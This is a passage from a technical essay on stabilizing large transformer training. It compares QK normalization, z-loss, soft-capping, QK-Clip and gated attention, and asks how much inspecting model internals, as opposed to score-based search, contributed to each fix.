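Later teams that understood the problem did not always choose this fix. Hu and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter test model at a high learning rate and recorded the mean and variance of its hidden states (the vectors passing between layers). Two runs had nearly the same loss, but the variance climbed steadily in the one that later diverged and stayed flat in the other. The gradient norm also climbed in the run that diverged, so a laboratory searching blindly would have had some warning, but no hint that attention scores were one of the sources.

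QK normalization fixed the growth in the test model but made training 34% slower. Hu and colleagues left it out of YuLan-Mini because careful starting weights and a learned multiplier on each weight matrix had already kept the test model stable. The slowdown depends heavily on the software. Anson and Aitchison measured a difference of only about 10% between QK normalization and their own method, which needs less compute.

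Long texts are a more serious problem for QK normalization. Raschka's account of why Cohere dropped it from Tiny Aya is based on a remark one of the developers made to him. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026), a study of how design choices affect extending models to longer texts, supports the remark. It reports that QK normalization harms performance on long texts, and that normalizing each head separately makes the harm slightly worse. It credits a 2025 paper with noticing the effect first.

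The research institute Ai2 studied QK normalization as one of four design choices in an ablation sweep over models that differ only in architecture. It pretrained each model on 140 billion tokens and then extended it to handle texts of about 64,000 tokens, using roughly 160,000 GPU-hours in total. Such a sweep can reveal a side effect that a team watching its attention logits during pretraining would probably miss, because those logits would look healthy.

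Govindarajan and colleagues point to a possible cause, although they worked mainly on images. QK normalization discards the length of each query, so a token can no longer make its own attention sharper or more diffuse than that of other tokens. Their alternative, called QUEST, normalizes only the keys:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(Q\hat{K}^{\top}\right)V$$

With QUEST, each token still controls how sharp its attention is, and no key can draw attention from every token just by being long. On the small image model, QUEST reached 73.4%, against 72.6% for standard attention. In a toy task designed for the paper, it found the correct solution in 58% of runs, while the versions that normalize both queries and keys almost never did. The task's design favours QUEST, however, because it puts useful information in the length of the vectors.

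Anson and Aitchison had another reason to look for a replacement. Some language models use multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by never building the full queries and keys while the model generates text. QK normalization needs the full vectors, so it fits this design badly. Their method, QuacK, adjusts the learning rates instead:

$$\eta_Q \propto \frac{1}{\lVert W_K\rVert}, \qquad \eta_K \propto \frac{1}{\lVert W_Q\rVert}$$

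With QuacK, the query weights take smaller steps as the key weights grow, and vice versa, which cancels the amplification in the formula for $\Delta L$. In the 1-billion-parameter models, QuacK stayed stable at a learning rate of 0.03. It did slightly worse than QK normalization in standard attention. In latent attention, it did better than QK-Clip, which shrinks the weights whenever a logit passes a threshold. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps and used a single architecture, so it is uncertain whether QuacK holds up in a full-length run.

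Both groups designed their replacements by reasoning about the attention formula rather than by making a new diagnosis of a failing run. But they relied on published measurements of exploding logits, including those from ViT-22B, to decide what to control, so inspection contributed to the designs even though they could have worked out much of the arithmetic without it.

### What inspection contributed

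Inspection made almost no difference to the discovery of QK normalization. Earlier work on translation had come close to the fix, and Henry and colleagues then found it by conjecture, using small models and little compute. Liu and colleagues reached it through inspection, but a year later.

The advantage of diagnostics is less clear for choosing the fix. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss began to rise within 2,000 steps, so a 5,000-step trial would show whether a candidate prevented the early failure. Thirty such trials would take 150,000 steps, which is about a third of the compute of the final ViT-22B run if compute per step is proportional to model size. A laboratory with Google's resources could have run them without diagnostics, and would have had a good chance of including the right candidate, since *Swin Transformer V2* had already recommended cosine attention for training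 large image models. Measuring the logits made most of these trials unnecessary, which probably saved weeks of work and a lot of compute. The measurement would have helped a group without the compute for thirty such trials far more.

Inspection probably mattered most as a reason to trust the fix at full size. Stability for 5,000 steps at 8 billion parameters is weak evidence of stability for 177,000 steps at 22 billion. Hu and colleagues, for example, chose settings that were stable on a 50-million-parameter model, but their full-size model was still unstable with them. The ViT-22B team knew that its logits had passed 50,000 and that normalization would hold them to about 11 before the learned scales were applied. The team therefore had reason to expect the fix to work in the larger model, where a wrong guess could have wasted up to 700,000 core-hours. A laboratory searching blindly would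 have had to take that risk or reduce it with longer trials at intermediate sizes.

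## Z-loss and logit soft-capping

QK normalization limits the attention logits but not the output logits. Teams that train large language models usually control the output logits with z-loss, and sometimes with soft-capping. Researchers had published both formulas years before anyone used them to stabilize a large language model. By contrast, researchers designed QK-Clip, a newer way to limit attention logits, after watching the largest attention logit grow in their own models.

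### Why output logits can drift

For output logits $z_1, \dots, z_V$, one for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the denominator of the softmax is

$$Z = \sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}$$

Adding a constant $a$ to every logit multiplies both $Z$ and every $e^{z_i}$ by $e^a$, so the probabilities stay the same but $\log Z$ rises by $a$.

The prediction loss can't correct this, because its sensitivity to logit $z_i$ is $p_i - y_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Both the $p_i$ and the $y_i$ add up to 1, so the sensitivities add up to zero. Z-loss supplies a pull on the overall level by adding the term

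$$\mathcal{L}_z = \lambda\,(\log Z)^2$$

The derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, so the combined sensitivity becomes

$$p_i - y_i + 2\lambda\,(\log Z)\,p_i$$

These terms add up to $2\lambda \log Z$, so gradient descent now raises the logits if they have drifted down and $\log Z$ is negative, and lowers them if $\log Z$ is positive.

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The table shows the penalty at $\lambda = 0.0001$, the usual setting, for different constants, each added to all three logits.

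| Constant added | Logits | $\log Z$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2.41 | 0.0006 |
| −2.41 | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 | 0 | 0 |
| −100 | −98, −99, −100 | −97.59 | 0.95 |
| −1,001 | −999, −1,000, −1,001 | −998.59 | 99.7 |

In exact arithmetic, all four rows give the same probabilities. In bfloat16, the three logits in the last row all round to −1,000, so the model would give each token a probability of one third. In the row with no penalty, the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities.

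The prediction loss does not push the overall logit level up or down, so something else must cause it to drift. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) traces the cause to the Adam optimizer. Each output logit is the dot product of the model's final vector $h$ and a learned vector $e_i$ for token $i$, so the average logit is the dot product of $h$ and the average token vector. The gradient for $e_i$ is $(p_i - y_i)h$. These gradients sum to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent leaves the average token vector unchanged. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, which differs from token to token, so the steps no longer cancel and the average token vector drifts.

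Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured the shift in released language models. The 99th percentile of its size was 264 in the basic GPT-2 model and 757 in Pythia-160M, but only about 8 in GPT-2 Large and about 3 in Pythia-1B, so the shift doesn't simply grow with model size. When Kim subtracted it from the logits, every model's perplexity stayed the same to two decimal places, so a laboratory that looked only at scores would have missed the shift.

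### From faster translation to PaLM

*Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Devlin, Zbib and colleagues, 2014) used the same penalty as z-loss to speed up translation. Its network had an output vocabulary of 32,000 words, so finding the probability of a single word meant computing all 32,000 scores to get $Z$. If $\log Z$ were always zero, the word's own score would be its log-probability, and the program could skip the other scores. Training therefore maximized the log-likelihood minus $\alpha(\log Z)^2$.

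With $\alpha = 0.1$, the average size of $\log Z$ on held-out text fell from 5.02 to 0.68, the average log-likelihood fell from −1.82 to −1.83, and lookups during translation ran about 15 times faster. With $\alpha = 1$, $\log Z$ was closer to zero, but the log-likelihood fell to −1.91. To stabilize training, Devlin and colleagues limited the size of each weight update. They did not present the penalty as an aid to stability.

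The penalty on $\log Z$ shares its name with a different loss. In *The Z-loss*, de Brébisson and Vincent (2016) proposed a replacement for the softmax loss whose training computation doesn't depend on the number of output classes. Their loss stays the same if every output is shifted or scaled by the same amount, so it could not pull drifting logits back. Hu and colleagues nevertheless cite it as the source of the z-loss in YuLan-Mini. Their coefficient of 0.0001 is the standard setting for the penalty on $\log Z$, so they almost certainly used that penalty and cited the wrong paper.

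Accounts of how the penalty reached large language models differ. Stollenwerk and colleagues credit PaLM, reported in 2022, while Kim finds the penalty earlier, in Mesh TensorFlow, a Google library for training large models that Noam Shazeer and others described in 2018. Kim's references don't include the 2014 translation paper, and any link between that paper and the Google library is undocumented. But Shazeer and Jacob Devlin both co-wrote the PaLM report. So the PaLM team included people who had worked with the formula for two different purposes, and it did not need to look inside a failing model to invent it.

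The PaLM team said it used z-loss for stability. According to Rybakov and colleagues, the output logits can diverge from the log-probabilities towards the end of training, and the team found that keeping $\log Z$ near zero made training more stable. Wortsman and colleagues give the coefficient as 0.0001, a thousandth of the value in the translation work. The description of the problem suggests that someone on the team had looked at the output logits, but it does not show whether they did so before deciding to use z-loss.

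Reasoning about number formats also leads to z-loss. A comment in T5X (2023), Google's code for training language models, lists two uses for it. Z-loss stops the logits from drifting so far from zero that bfloat16 rounding errors become unacceptable. It also encourages the logits to be normalized log-probabilities, which is what Devlin's group wanted in 2014.

Weight decay is an alternative remedy because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which also shrinks any shift the token vectors share. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the drift in small models trained without weight decay, and found that weight decay alone also reduced it in the larger models they tested. Many training recipes include weight decay for other reasons, so a laboratory that knew nothing about drift would often have been partly protected from it.

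### Whether a score would have picked out z-loss

Marin, an open project to develop language models, tested whether to make z-loss its default. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* concludes, "z-loss seems not harmful. We'll use it." A team that kept only changes that raised its scores would have dropped z-loss.

In another experiment on the same list, Marin's developers continued training an 8-billion-parameter model through a long "cooldown", a final stage with a falling learning rate. The logits exploded late in this stage, and z-loss reduced the problem, which is a better reason for using it. This experiment has a lower issue number than the default test, so the developers may have seen the explosion before they tested z-loss as a default. If so, they based the decision on a measurement of the logits as well as on scores showing that z-loss did no harm.

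*PLaMo-100B* (2024), a report on a 100-billion-parameter model for Japanese, also reports that it is uncertain whether z-loss stabilized training, although preliminary experiments showed no harm. The model's developers valued z-loss for monitoring, because it often moved more than the other losses or the test scores when training went wrong, for example because of a bug. Since z-loss depends on the output logits, a team that adds it as a remedy can also plot it as an internal diagnostic.

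*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Ai2's OLMo 2 models, describes a z-loss error that affected neither the prediction loss nor the results on later tests. The developers used two implementations of z-loss that gave the same penalty but different gradients. As a precaution, they discarded the training done with the second implementation and retrained from the point where its use began.

Controlled comparisons at ordinary settings also showed little difference in loss or perplexity. Kim continued training GPT-2 for 4,800 steps and got a perplexity of 21.046 without z-loss and 21.072 with it, averaged over three runs. Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters on 13.1 billion tokens each and found that the best loss at each size was almost the same with each remedy as with none.

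Differences between the remedies appear once the learning rate varies. Stollenwerk and colleagues used seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and left out weight decay so that it would not interfere. They measured learning-rate sensitivity, the average amount by which the final loss at each rate exceeds the best loss across those rates, so lower values are better.

| Parameters | No remedy | Z-loss | Soft-capping | Centering |
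|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 0.306 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| 29 million | 0.391 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| 57 million | 0.508 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.041 |
| 109 million | 0.344 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 221 million | 0.412 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.061 |

Their own method, centering, subtracts the average token vector from every token vector after each optimizer step, which removes the shared shift without changing any probability. They argue that z-loss and soft-capping treat only the symptoms, and in their measurements the average token vector still grew under both. Even so, soft-capping did about as well as centering. Z-loss reduced the sensitivity at every size, but training still occasionally diverged at very high rates.

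A possible reason is that z-loss acts unevenly. One very large logit raises $Z$ and incurs a penalty, but one very negative logit adds almost nothing to $Z$, so z-loss hardly affects it. A stronger penalty may help, since Stollenwerk and colleagues found signs that the best coefficient is above 0.0001, but it may also produce larger gradients. When Kim used 0.001 on GPT-2, the 99th percentile of the gradient norm was 47.8, against 5.6 without z-loss. However, Kim started from a model whose logits had already drifted by hundreds, and set the target for $\log Z$ at $\log V$ instead of zero, so a run with z-loss from the first step might not have such large gradients.

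The formula for z-loss thus existed first for another purpose, and nobody needed a measurement to find it. Choosing it did not strictly require one either, since a laboratory searching blind could have taken it from the 2014 paper or the Google library and seen its value in a sweep over learning rates. But such a laboratory would have had little reason to run that sweep for this failure until a large run had failed, and output logits tend to cause trouble after most of the compute has been used. Inspection probably did not speed up the discovery of this fix much, but a plot of $\log Z$ could have helped somebody avoid a late failure.

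### Soft-capping

Soft-capping replaces a logit $x$ with

$$c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{x}{c}\right)$$

where $c$ is the cap. With $c = 50$, a logit of 10 becomes 9.87, a logit of 50 becomes 38.1, and a logit of 200 becomes 49.97.

Soft-capping makes large logits hard to tell apart. Logits of 200 and 150 differ by 50, enough for a softmax to put almost all its weight on the larger one. After capping with $c = 50$ they are 49.97 and 49.75, and the first token gets only about 1.24 times the weight of the second. The slope of the function, $1 - \tanh^2(x/c)$, falls from 0.96 at a logit of 10 to 0.0013 at a logit of 200, so once a logit is far past the cap, the loss can barely raise or lower it.

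At the output layer, a cap also works against drift, because it makes the probabilities change when all the logits move together. With Gemma 2's output cap of 30, the drifted logits −98, −99 and −100 from the table above would all become about −29.9, giving each token a probability of about a third. The prediction loss therefore rises if the logits drift, and training corrects them. Stollenwerk and colleagues found that the average logit in their capped models stayed under control, at a negative value.

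The Gemma team was not the first to use the function. Rybakov and colleagues and Anson and Aitchison both credit it to a 2016 paper by Irwan Bello and others on using reinforcement learning to solve combinatorial problems, such as finding a short route through many cities. Like z-loss, soft-capping had an earlier use in a different setting.

Google's reasons for using soft-capping in Gemma 2 are less well documented. *QK-Clip*, a 2025 post on kexue.fm by one of the method's inventors, states that Gemma 2 used it to prevent the largest attention logit from exploding. The writer worked for Moonshot AI, a Chinese competitor, so this is a second-hand interpretation of Google's motives. It leaves open whether the Gemma team had seen exploding logits or added the cap as a precaution.

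According to the same post, Gemma 3 dropped soft-capping and switched to QK normalization. The writer guesses that Google had noticed that the logits before the tanh can keep growing even though the cap limits those after it, a flaw Moonshot's own tests had confirmed. The vanishing slope of the tanh makes this plausible. A team that checks only the capped values would miss the continuing growth in the weights.

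### Capping, clipping and normalization compared

Rybakov and colleagues, who compared QK normalization with capping on the 830-million-parameter model discussed earlier, also tested several alternatives. All of them trained at a learning rate of 0.006, but none did at 0.08. The table gives the highest rate at which each version trained and, for the best ones, the perplexity after 200 billion tokens at the ordinary rate of 0.0003.

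| Change to the model | Highest stable learning rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | 11.19 |
| Halving every attention logit | 0.008 | – |
| Clipped softmax | 0.008 | – |
| Rescaled weight matrices (Zhai and colleagues' method) | 0.02 | – |
| Learned multipliers after each block (LayerScale) | 0.02 | – |
| Soft-capping at 50 | 0.04 | 11.24 |
| QK normalization | 0.04 | 10.84 |
| QK normalization, plus normalization after two more layers | 0.04 | 10.87 |
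| QK normalization and soft-capping | 0.06 | 11.00 |
| Normalization after the query, key and value layer instead of before it | 0.06 | 10.85 |

Clipped softmax, which Rybakov and colleagues took from a 2023 paper by Bondarenko and others, works on the attention weights instead of the logits. It stretches the weights slightly, to a range from −0.03 to 1.03, and clips them to between 0 and 1, so a weight under about 0.028 becomes exactly 0 and one over about 0.972 becomes exactly 1. Clipped weights pass back no gradient, so training stops pushing the outliers further. In this test, clipped softmax helped much less than limiting the logits. Halving the logits helped equally little, presumably because logits that keep growing soon offset the halving.

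The researchers chose these changes after comparing the size of every linear layer's output in a run that converged and one that diverged. Three layers stood out in the diverging run: the one that produces queries, keys and values, the one that follows the attention step, and the last layer of each feed-forward block (the part of a transformer that processes each token separately). They therefore added normalization after the other two layers as well as to the queries and keys. This made no difference to the highest stable learning rate.

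The measurement had narrowed the search to three places, and a sweep showed that only one of them mattered. Rybakov and colleagues then left the feed-forward layers unchanged and found the two versions that trained at 0.06. Each setting was run with one random seed, so the advantage of these versions over plain QK normalization could be partly luck.

The formula for soft-capping does not depend on internal measurements. A lab searching without diagnostics could have found the method with a stress test, but not by comparing scores at the ordinary learning rate. However much measurement influenced Google's choice, the gain was small, and it was short-lived if Gemma 3 did drop the method after one generation.

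### QK-Clip

Moonshot's engineers needed a new remedy because two of their choices had made the usual ones unattractive. They had switched from Adam to Muon, a newer optimizer that they verified on Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model. They also used multi-head latent attention, which rules out QK normalization.

The number they watched was the largest attention logit in each layer, taken over all tokens in the batch:

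$$S_{\max} = \max_{i,j}\; q_i \cdot k_j$$

In Moonlight it climbed to about 120 and then fell without intervention. In models of more than 100 billion parameters it kept climbing at a steady or increasing pace. According to the post, such growth may only waste an attention head, or it may lead to gradient spikes or the collapse of the run. A laboratory without this measurement would have learned of the problem only if gradients spiked or the run collapsed.

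kexue.fm also offers a tentative explanation of why Muon makes the problem worse. An Adam update changes a weight matrix mostly along a few directions. Muon gives every direction in the update the same strength, so some part of it is more likely to line up with a direction in which the weights are already large. Query and key weights multiply each other, which compounds the growth. Muon is not the only culprit, though, because the engineers also found exploding logits when they examined DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model trained with Adam.

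They tried several indirect remedies, and all failed. Stronger weight decay would have held the logits down but hurt performance too much. Lower learning rates for the query and key weights did not work, and neither did stronger weight decay on those weights alone. They then normalized three of the four query and key components, the ones that latent attention builds during generation. This controlled the logits, but the model did very badly on long texts.

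The method that worked uses the measured logit directly. In its final form, with a threshold $\tau$, the training program repeats these steps:

1. Let the optimizer update the weights as usual.
2. For each attention head, look up $S_{\max}$, the largest logit in that head.
3. If $S_{\max}$ is at most $\tau$, leave the head alone.
4. Otherwise, compute $\gamma = \tau / S_{\max}$ and multiply the head's query weights and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each.

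Suppose that $\tau = 100$ and the largest logit in a head is 144. Then $\gamma$ is about 0.694 and its square root is about 0.833. Each logit is a product of a query and a key, so scaling both by 0.833 multiplies the logit by $0.833^2$, which returns the largest one to 100. In latent attention, all the heads share one part of the key weights. The program leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching query weights by the full $\gamma$.

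The first version of the rule used one $S_{\max}$ for a whole layer and shrank all its heads together. It kept the logits down, but when the engineers plotted the heads separately, they saw that only a few in each layer had exploding logits. The rule was repeatedly shrinking the others unnecessarily, and a head that loses 1% each time keeps less than 1% of its original scale after 500 rounds. Plotting the heads separately led to an improvement in a fix that already appeared to work.

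Moonshot trained the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 for about 220,000 steps using QK-Clip with a threshold of 100. Heads began to exceed the threshold after about 7,000 steps, and for a long time Muon pushed the logits up while QK-Clip brought them back down. After about 70,000 steps, every head had dropped below 100 and QK-Clip stopped acting. In small models, even a threshold of 30 made no substantial difference to performance, which is why the writer believes the method does no harm. Moonshot did not train Kimi K2 without QK-Clip for comparison, so the run doesn't show how bad the failure would have been.

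Anson and Aitchison, who also trained with Muon, got results less favourable to QK-Clip. It did worse than QuacK with latent attention, and it became unstable at a learning rate of 0.03. In latent attention its loss was too high to fit on their plot. They tried thresholds of 30 and 100. Limiting the size of the logits after each step evidently doesn't guarantee that a single step is small enough.

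One of Anson and Aitchison's results seems to contradict Moonshot's experience. When they multiplied the learning rate of the query and key weights by a small constant, training at 0.03 became stable, although the loss was worse than with QuacK. Moonshot's engineers had tried lower rates for the same weights without success. The length of the runs may explain the difference, since Kimi K2's logits first passed 100 at about step 7,000 and Anson and Aitchison's runs lasted only 5,000 steps. Model size and learning rate also differed.

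The case that inspection led to the fix is stronger for QK-Clip than for z-loss or soft-capping. The formulas for those two came from work on translation and on combinatorial problems, while QK-Clip's was not taken from earlier work in this way. The writer does credit a DeepSeek method for balancing the load in its models as an influence, and that method also uses a hand-written rule to adjust the model in response to a signal. But the signal in QK-Clip is the largest attention logit, so nobody could have written or run the rule without measuring that number. This makes the account of its discovery easier to believe than most, because the writer can't have found the fix by trial and added the explanation afterward.

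Implementing the rule also takes engineering work, because the program has to record each head's largest logit and rescale weight matrices split across many processors. Moonshot judged this worthwhile for training a trillion-parameter model.

A laboratory relying on blind search might still have trained a comparable model. It could have given up latent attention, used more memory and adopted QK normalization, or it could have gone back to Adam. It might also have reasoned its way to something like QuacK, which doesn't use the size of any logit, though QuacK's inventors had other people's measurements to go on. Inspection gave Moonshot a remedy that let it keep both Muon and latent attention in its largest run, at a time when no published alternative allowed this.

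## Gated attention

Of the four remedies, gated attention looks most like a product of blind search. Qiu and colleagues, most of whom work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained about 30 variants, compared their scores, and then looked inside the trained models to explain why the best one worked. But two years earlier, three Qualcomm researchers had designed nearly the same gate after tracing extreme values inside smaller networks.

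### Where a gate can go

A head's output for token $i$ is $y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}v_j$, where $A_{ij}$ are the softmax weights and $v_j$ the value vectors. The gate that Qiu and colleagues settled on multiplies this output by factors computed from the same token:

$$y_i' = y_i \odot \sigma(x_iW_\theta), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the token's normalized vector as it enters the layer, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a factor between 0 and 1, giving about 0.05 for −3, 0.5 for 0 and 0.95 for 3.

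Qiu and colleagues tested such a gate in five positions: on the queries, the keys, the values, the output of each head, and the combined output of all the heads. They also compared a separate factor for every number in a head's output with a single factor for the whole head, and factors shared by all heads with factors specific to each head. In some variants they added the gate's output instead of multiplying by it, or replaced the sigmoid with the SiLU function.

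### The sweep

SwitchHead, an earlier method by Róbert Csordás and others, gives an attention layer several sets of projections, called experts, and uses sigmoid scores to choose among them for each token. In their introduction, Qiu and colleagues report training five versions of it. Their ordinary model had a perplexity of 6.026, and a version that used eight key-and-value experts at once reached 5.847. The best version, at 5.808, had only one expert, for the values, so the sigmoid had nothing to choose between and only scaled the value vectors. Comparing perplexities, without examining activations, was enough to suggest that the scaling accounted for much of the gain.

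To isolate the effect of gating, the group used a mixture-of-experts model, which splits its feed-forward blocks into many experts and runs only a few of them for each token. The model has 15 billion parameters, of which about 2.5 billion are active at a time. They trained each variant on 400 billion tokens, which is a lot of compute for comparing small changes. Since a gate adds parameters, they also trained ungated models enlarged in other ways.

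| Change to the model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 | 5.979 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 |
| Gate on the queries | 201 | 5.981 |
| Gate on the keys | 25 | 6.016 |
| Gate on the values | 25 | 5.820 |
| Gate on each head's output, one factor per number | 201 | 5.761 |
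| Gate on each head's output, one factor per head | 1.6 | 5.792 |
| Gate on the combined output | 100 | 6.017 |

Gating each head's output worked best. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 52.9% to 55.3%. But on C-Eval, a test in Chinese, the ungated model with four more experts scored 63.2%, compared with 62.2% for the best gated model. The researchers give one score per variant without a margin of error, so small differences may be noise. However, the best gate beat the best enlarged model by 0.19, while the three enlarged models differed from each other by less than 0.03.

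The researchers also found the stability benefit without inspecting the models' internals. When they trained dense 1.7-billion-parameter models on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate improved perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130 but nearly eliminated the loss spikes. The loss is a symptom signal that any laboratory plots. The researchers then stress-tested the gate with 48 layers instead of 28 and higher learning rates, narrowing the feed-forward blocks of the gated models to keep parameter counts equal.

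| Training data | Learning rate | Perplexity without a gate | Perplexity with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion tokens | 0.004 | 7.421 | 7.288 |
| 400 billion tokens | 0.008 | 9.195 | 7.325 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.0053 | 7.363 | 7.101 |
| 1 trillion tokens | 0.008 | diverged | 7.078 |

In the 1-trillion-token test, the ungated model diverged at a learning rate of 0.008, while the gated model trained normally. Raising the rate from 0.0053 to 0.008 improved the gated model's perplexity by 0.023, a small part of its total advantage. The gate was therefore most useful as protection against choosing too high a rate. The gate slowed training by less than 2%.

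The group also tried sandwich normalization, an older remedy that normalizes the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers before adding them to the token vectors. It stabilized training at a learning rate of 0.008 on 400 billion tokens, but its perplexity of 7.407 was hardly better than that of the ungated model at the lower rate. A sweep could rank gating and sandwich normalization by their scores alone.

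### What inspection added afterwards

After the sweep, the researchers measured attention sinks and massive activations. An attention sink is an uninformative token, usually the first, that receives a large share of the attention. A massive activation is a hidden-state value far larger than its neighbours, often found in a sink token's vector.

Sinks arise because softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't give zero weight to every token, even when it would be best to contribute nothing. It can come close to contributing nothing by putting most of the weight on a token with a very small value vector. Suppose a head puts 98% of its weight on the first of 4,096 tokens and spreads the rest evenly. The first token's logit must then exceed each of the others by about 12.2. A gate shrinks the output by a similar amount when $x_iW_\theta$ is −3.9, since $\sigma(-3.9) \approx 0.02$, and the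 attention logits can stay small.

In the ungated 15-billion-parameter model, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer. With the best gate, the average fell to 4.8%. The largest activation, also averaged across layers, fell from 1,053 to 94.

| Gate | Average factor | First-token attention | Mean largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
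| None | – | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Head output, one factor per number | 0.116 | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| Head output, one factor per head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Head output, factors shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| Values | 0.221 | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Head output, factors that ignore the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Head output, factors never below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

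Some of these gates would have been hard to tell apart by their scores alone. The model with a single factor for each head had a perplexity of 5.792, and the model with factors shared between heads had a perplexity of 5.801. But the first token still received 30.1% of the attention in the model with shared factors, about four times as much as in the other.

Gating the values lowered the largest activation almost as far as the best gate did, but it reduced the attention sink only from 46.7% to 29.7%. Qiu and colleagues overstate this result when they describe the gate as not reducing the sink. They concluded that a model can have attention sinks without massive activations. Comparing scores could not have supported this conclusion, because sinks and massive activations are both internal to the model.

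The gate whose factors never fall below 0.5 left the sink almost untouched but still achieved nearly half of the full gain in perplexity. Much of the gain at ordinary settings therefore comes from something other than removing the sink. The researchers point out that a head applies two learned matrices in a row, one to produce the values and one to process its output. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so adding a non-linear step between them lets the layer compute more. Further ablations supported this explanation. In one, normalizing each head's output, which adds almost no parameters, lowered perplexity to 5.847. In this case, sweeps could help explain the fix as well as find it.

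Inspection was less successful at explaining stability. The researchers suggested that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in bfloat16, the number format behind the output-logit failures described earlier. If large activations were the whole problem, clipping them should have worked. But when the researchers clipped the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers at 300, and then at 100, training still failed at a learning rate of 0.008. Clipping was the obvious fix to try after measuring the activations, but the sweep had already found one that worked.

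*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from largely the same team, offers a reason. The team trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens each and clipped the activations. Without a gate, training diverged at any clipping threshold of 100 or lower, and at 1,000 the loss often spiked and ended slightly higher, at 1.970 instead of 1.964. With a gate, the model trained even when they clipped at 10. They argue that extreme values help the model rescale a head's output. A softmax divides by the sum over all tokens, so one very large logit scales down everything else in the output. A gate can do this scaling directly, which makes the extreme values unnecessary.

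This account also led them to add a new gate after the normalization layers, which lowered the gated model's loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The gain is small, but the idea came from studying activations, and the earlier sweep of attention gates had not included it.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), by another group, confirmed that the gate has to respond to the text. Gates computed from the current token's vector eliminated the sinks when each head or each channel had its own factor. Fixed gates, and gates that depended only on a token's position or identity, left strong sinks.

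The absence of a sink also prompted Qiu and colleagues to test their models on longer texts. They continued training at 32,000 tokens, then extended the models to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales the encoding of positions. On RULER, a benchmark that requires finding and combining information in long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, before the extension, they had scored almost the same, 79.8 and 79.5. A laboratory that compared only scores could still have found the benefit by testing longer texts, but would have had less reason to expect one.

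### The same gate from a diagnosis

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) wanted to store a model's numbers in 8 bits so that it would run on less hardware. Eight bits allow 256 levels. If those levels have to cover the range from −735 to 735, they are about 5.8 apart, and an ordinary value near 1 rounds to zero.

They began with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean in the outputs of two late feed-forward layers. The outliers occurred in only a few dimensions, and more than 97% of them coincided with separator tokens, full stops and commas. The attention head that handled the dimension with the most outliers put almost all its weight on those same tokens. Their value vectors were small, so the head left most token vectors nearly unchanged. In an image model, uninformative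 patches such as background played the same role.

From these observations they built a hypothesis in four steps:

1. Some heads need to leave a token's vector as it is, and do so by attending to uninformative tokens with small values.
2. This requires a wide gap between attention logits. Weights of exactly zero would need an infinite gap.
3. The normalization before the softmax shrinks large values, so the feed-forward layer before it has to produce even larger ones.
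4. The softmax never reaches exactly zero, so its gradient keeps pushing the outliers up for as long as training lasts.

They proposed two ways to let a head contribute nothing without extreme values. One was clipped softmax, which allows weights of exactly zero, and the other was

$$\sigma(G(x)) \odot \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $G$ is a small learned function that gives each head one number per token. This is almost the same as the version with one factor per head that Qiu and colleagues tested two years later.

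In BERT, the gate cut the largest value in the attention layers' output from 735 to 39. Perplexity barely changed, from 4.49 to 4.45, but after conversion to 8 bits it was 4.65 with the gate and about 1,300 without. In the largest language model tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, the gate slightly worsened perplexity before conversion, from 12.13 to 12.21. Clipped softmax did well on BERT and the image model but badly on a 125-million-parameter language model, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. They were cautious about claiming any gain in ordinary scores and did not present the gate as a cure for unstable training.

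Their diagnosis therefore had little immediate effect on unstable training. Clipped softmax helped little in the stress test by Rybakov's group, and that test did not include the gate. Bondarenko's group had shown in 2023 why a head might need a gate, but teams training large models did not yet have evidence that it would keep their runs from failing.

### Earlier gates and later diagnoses

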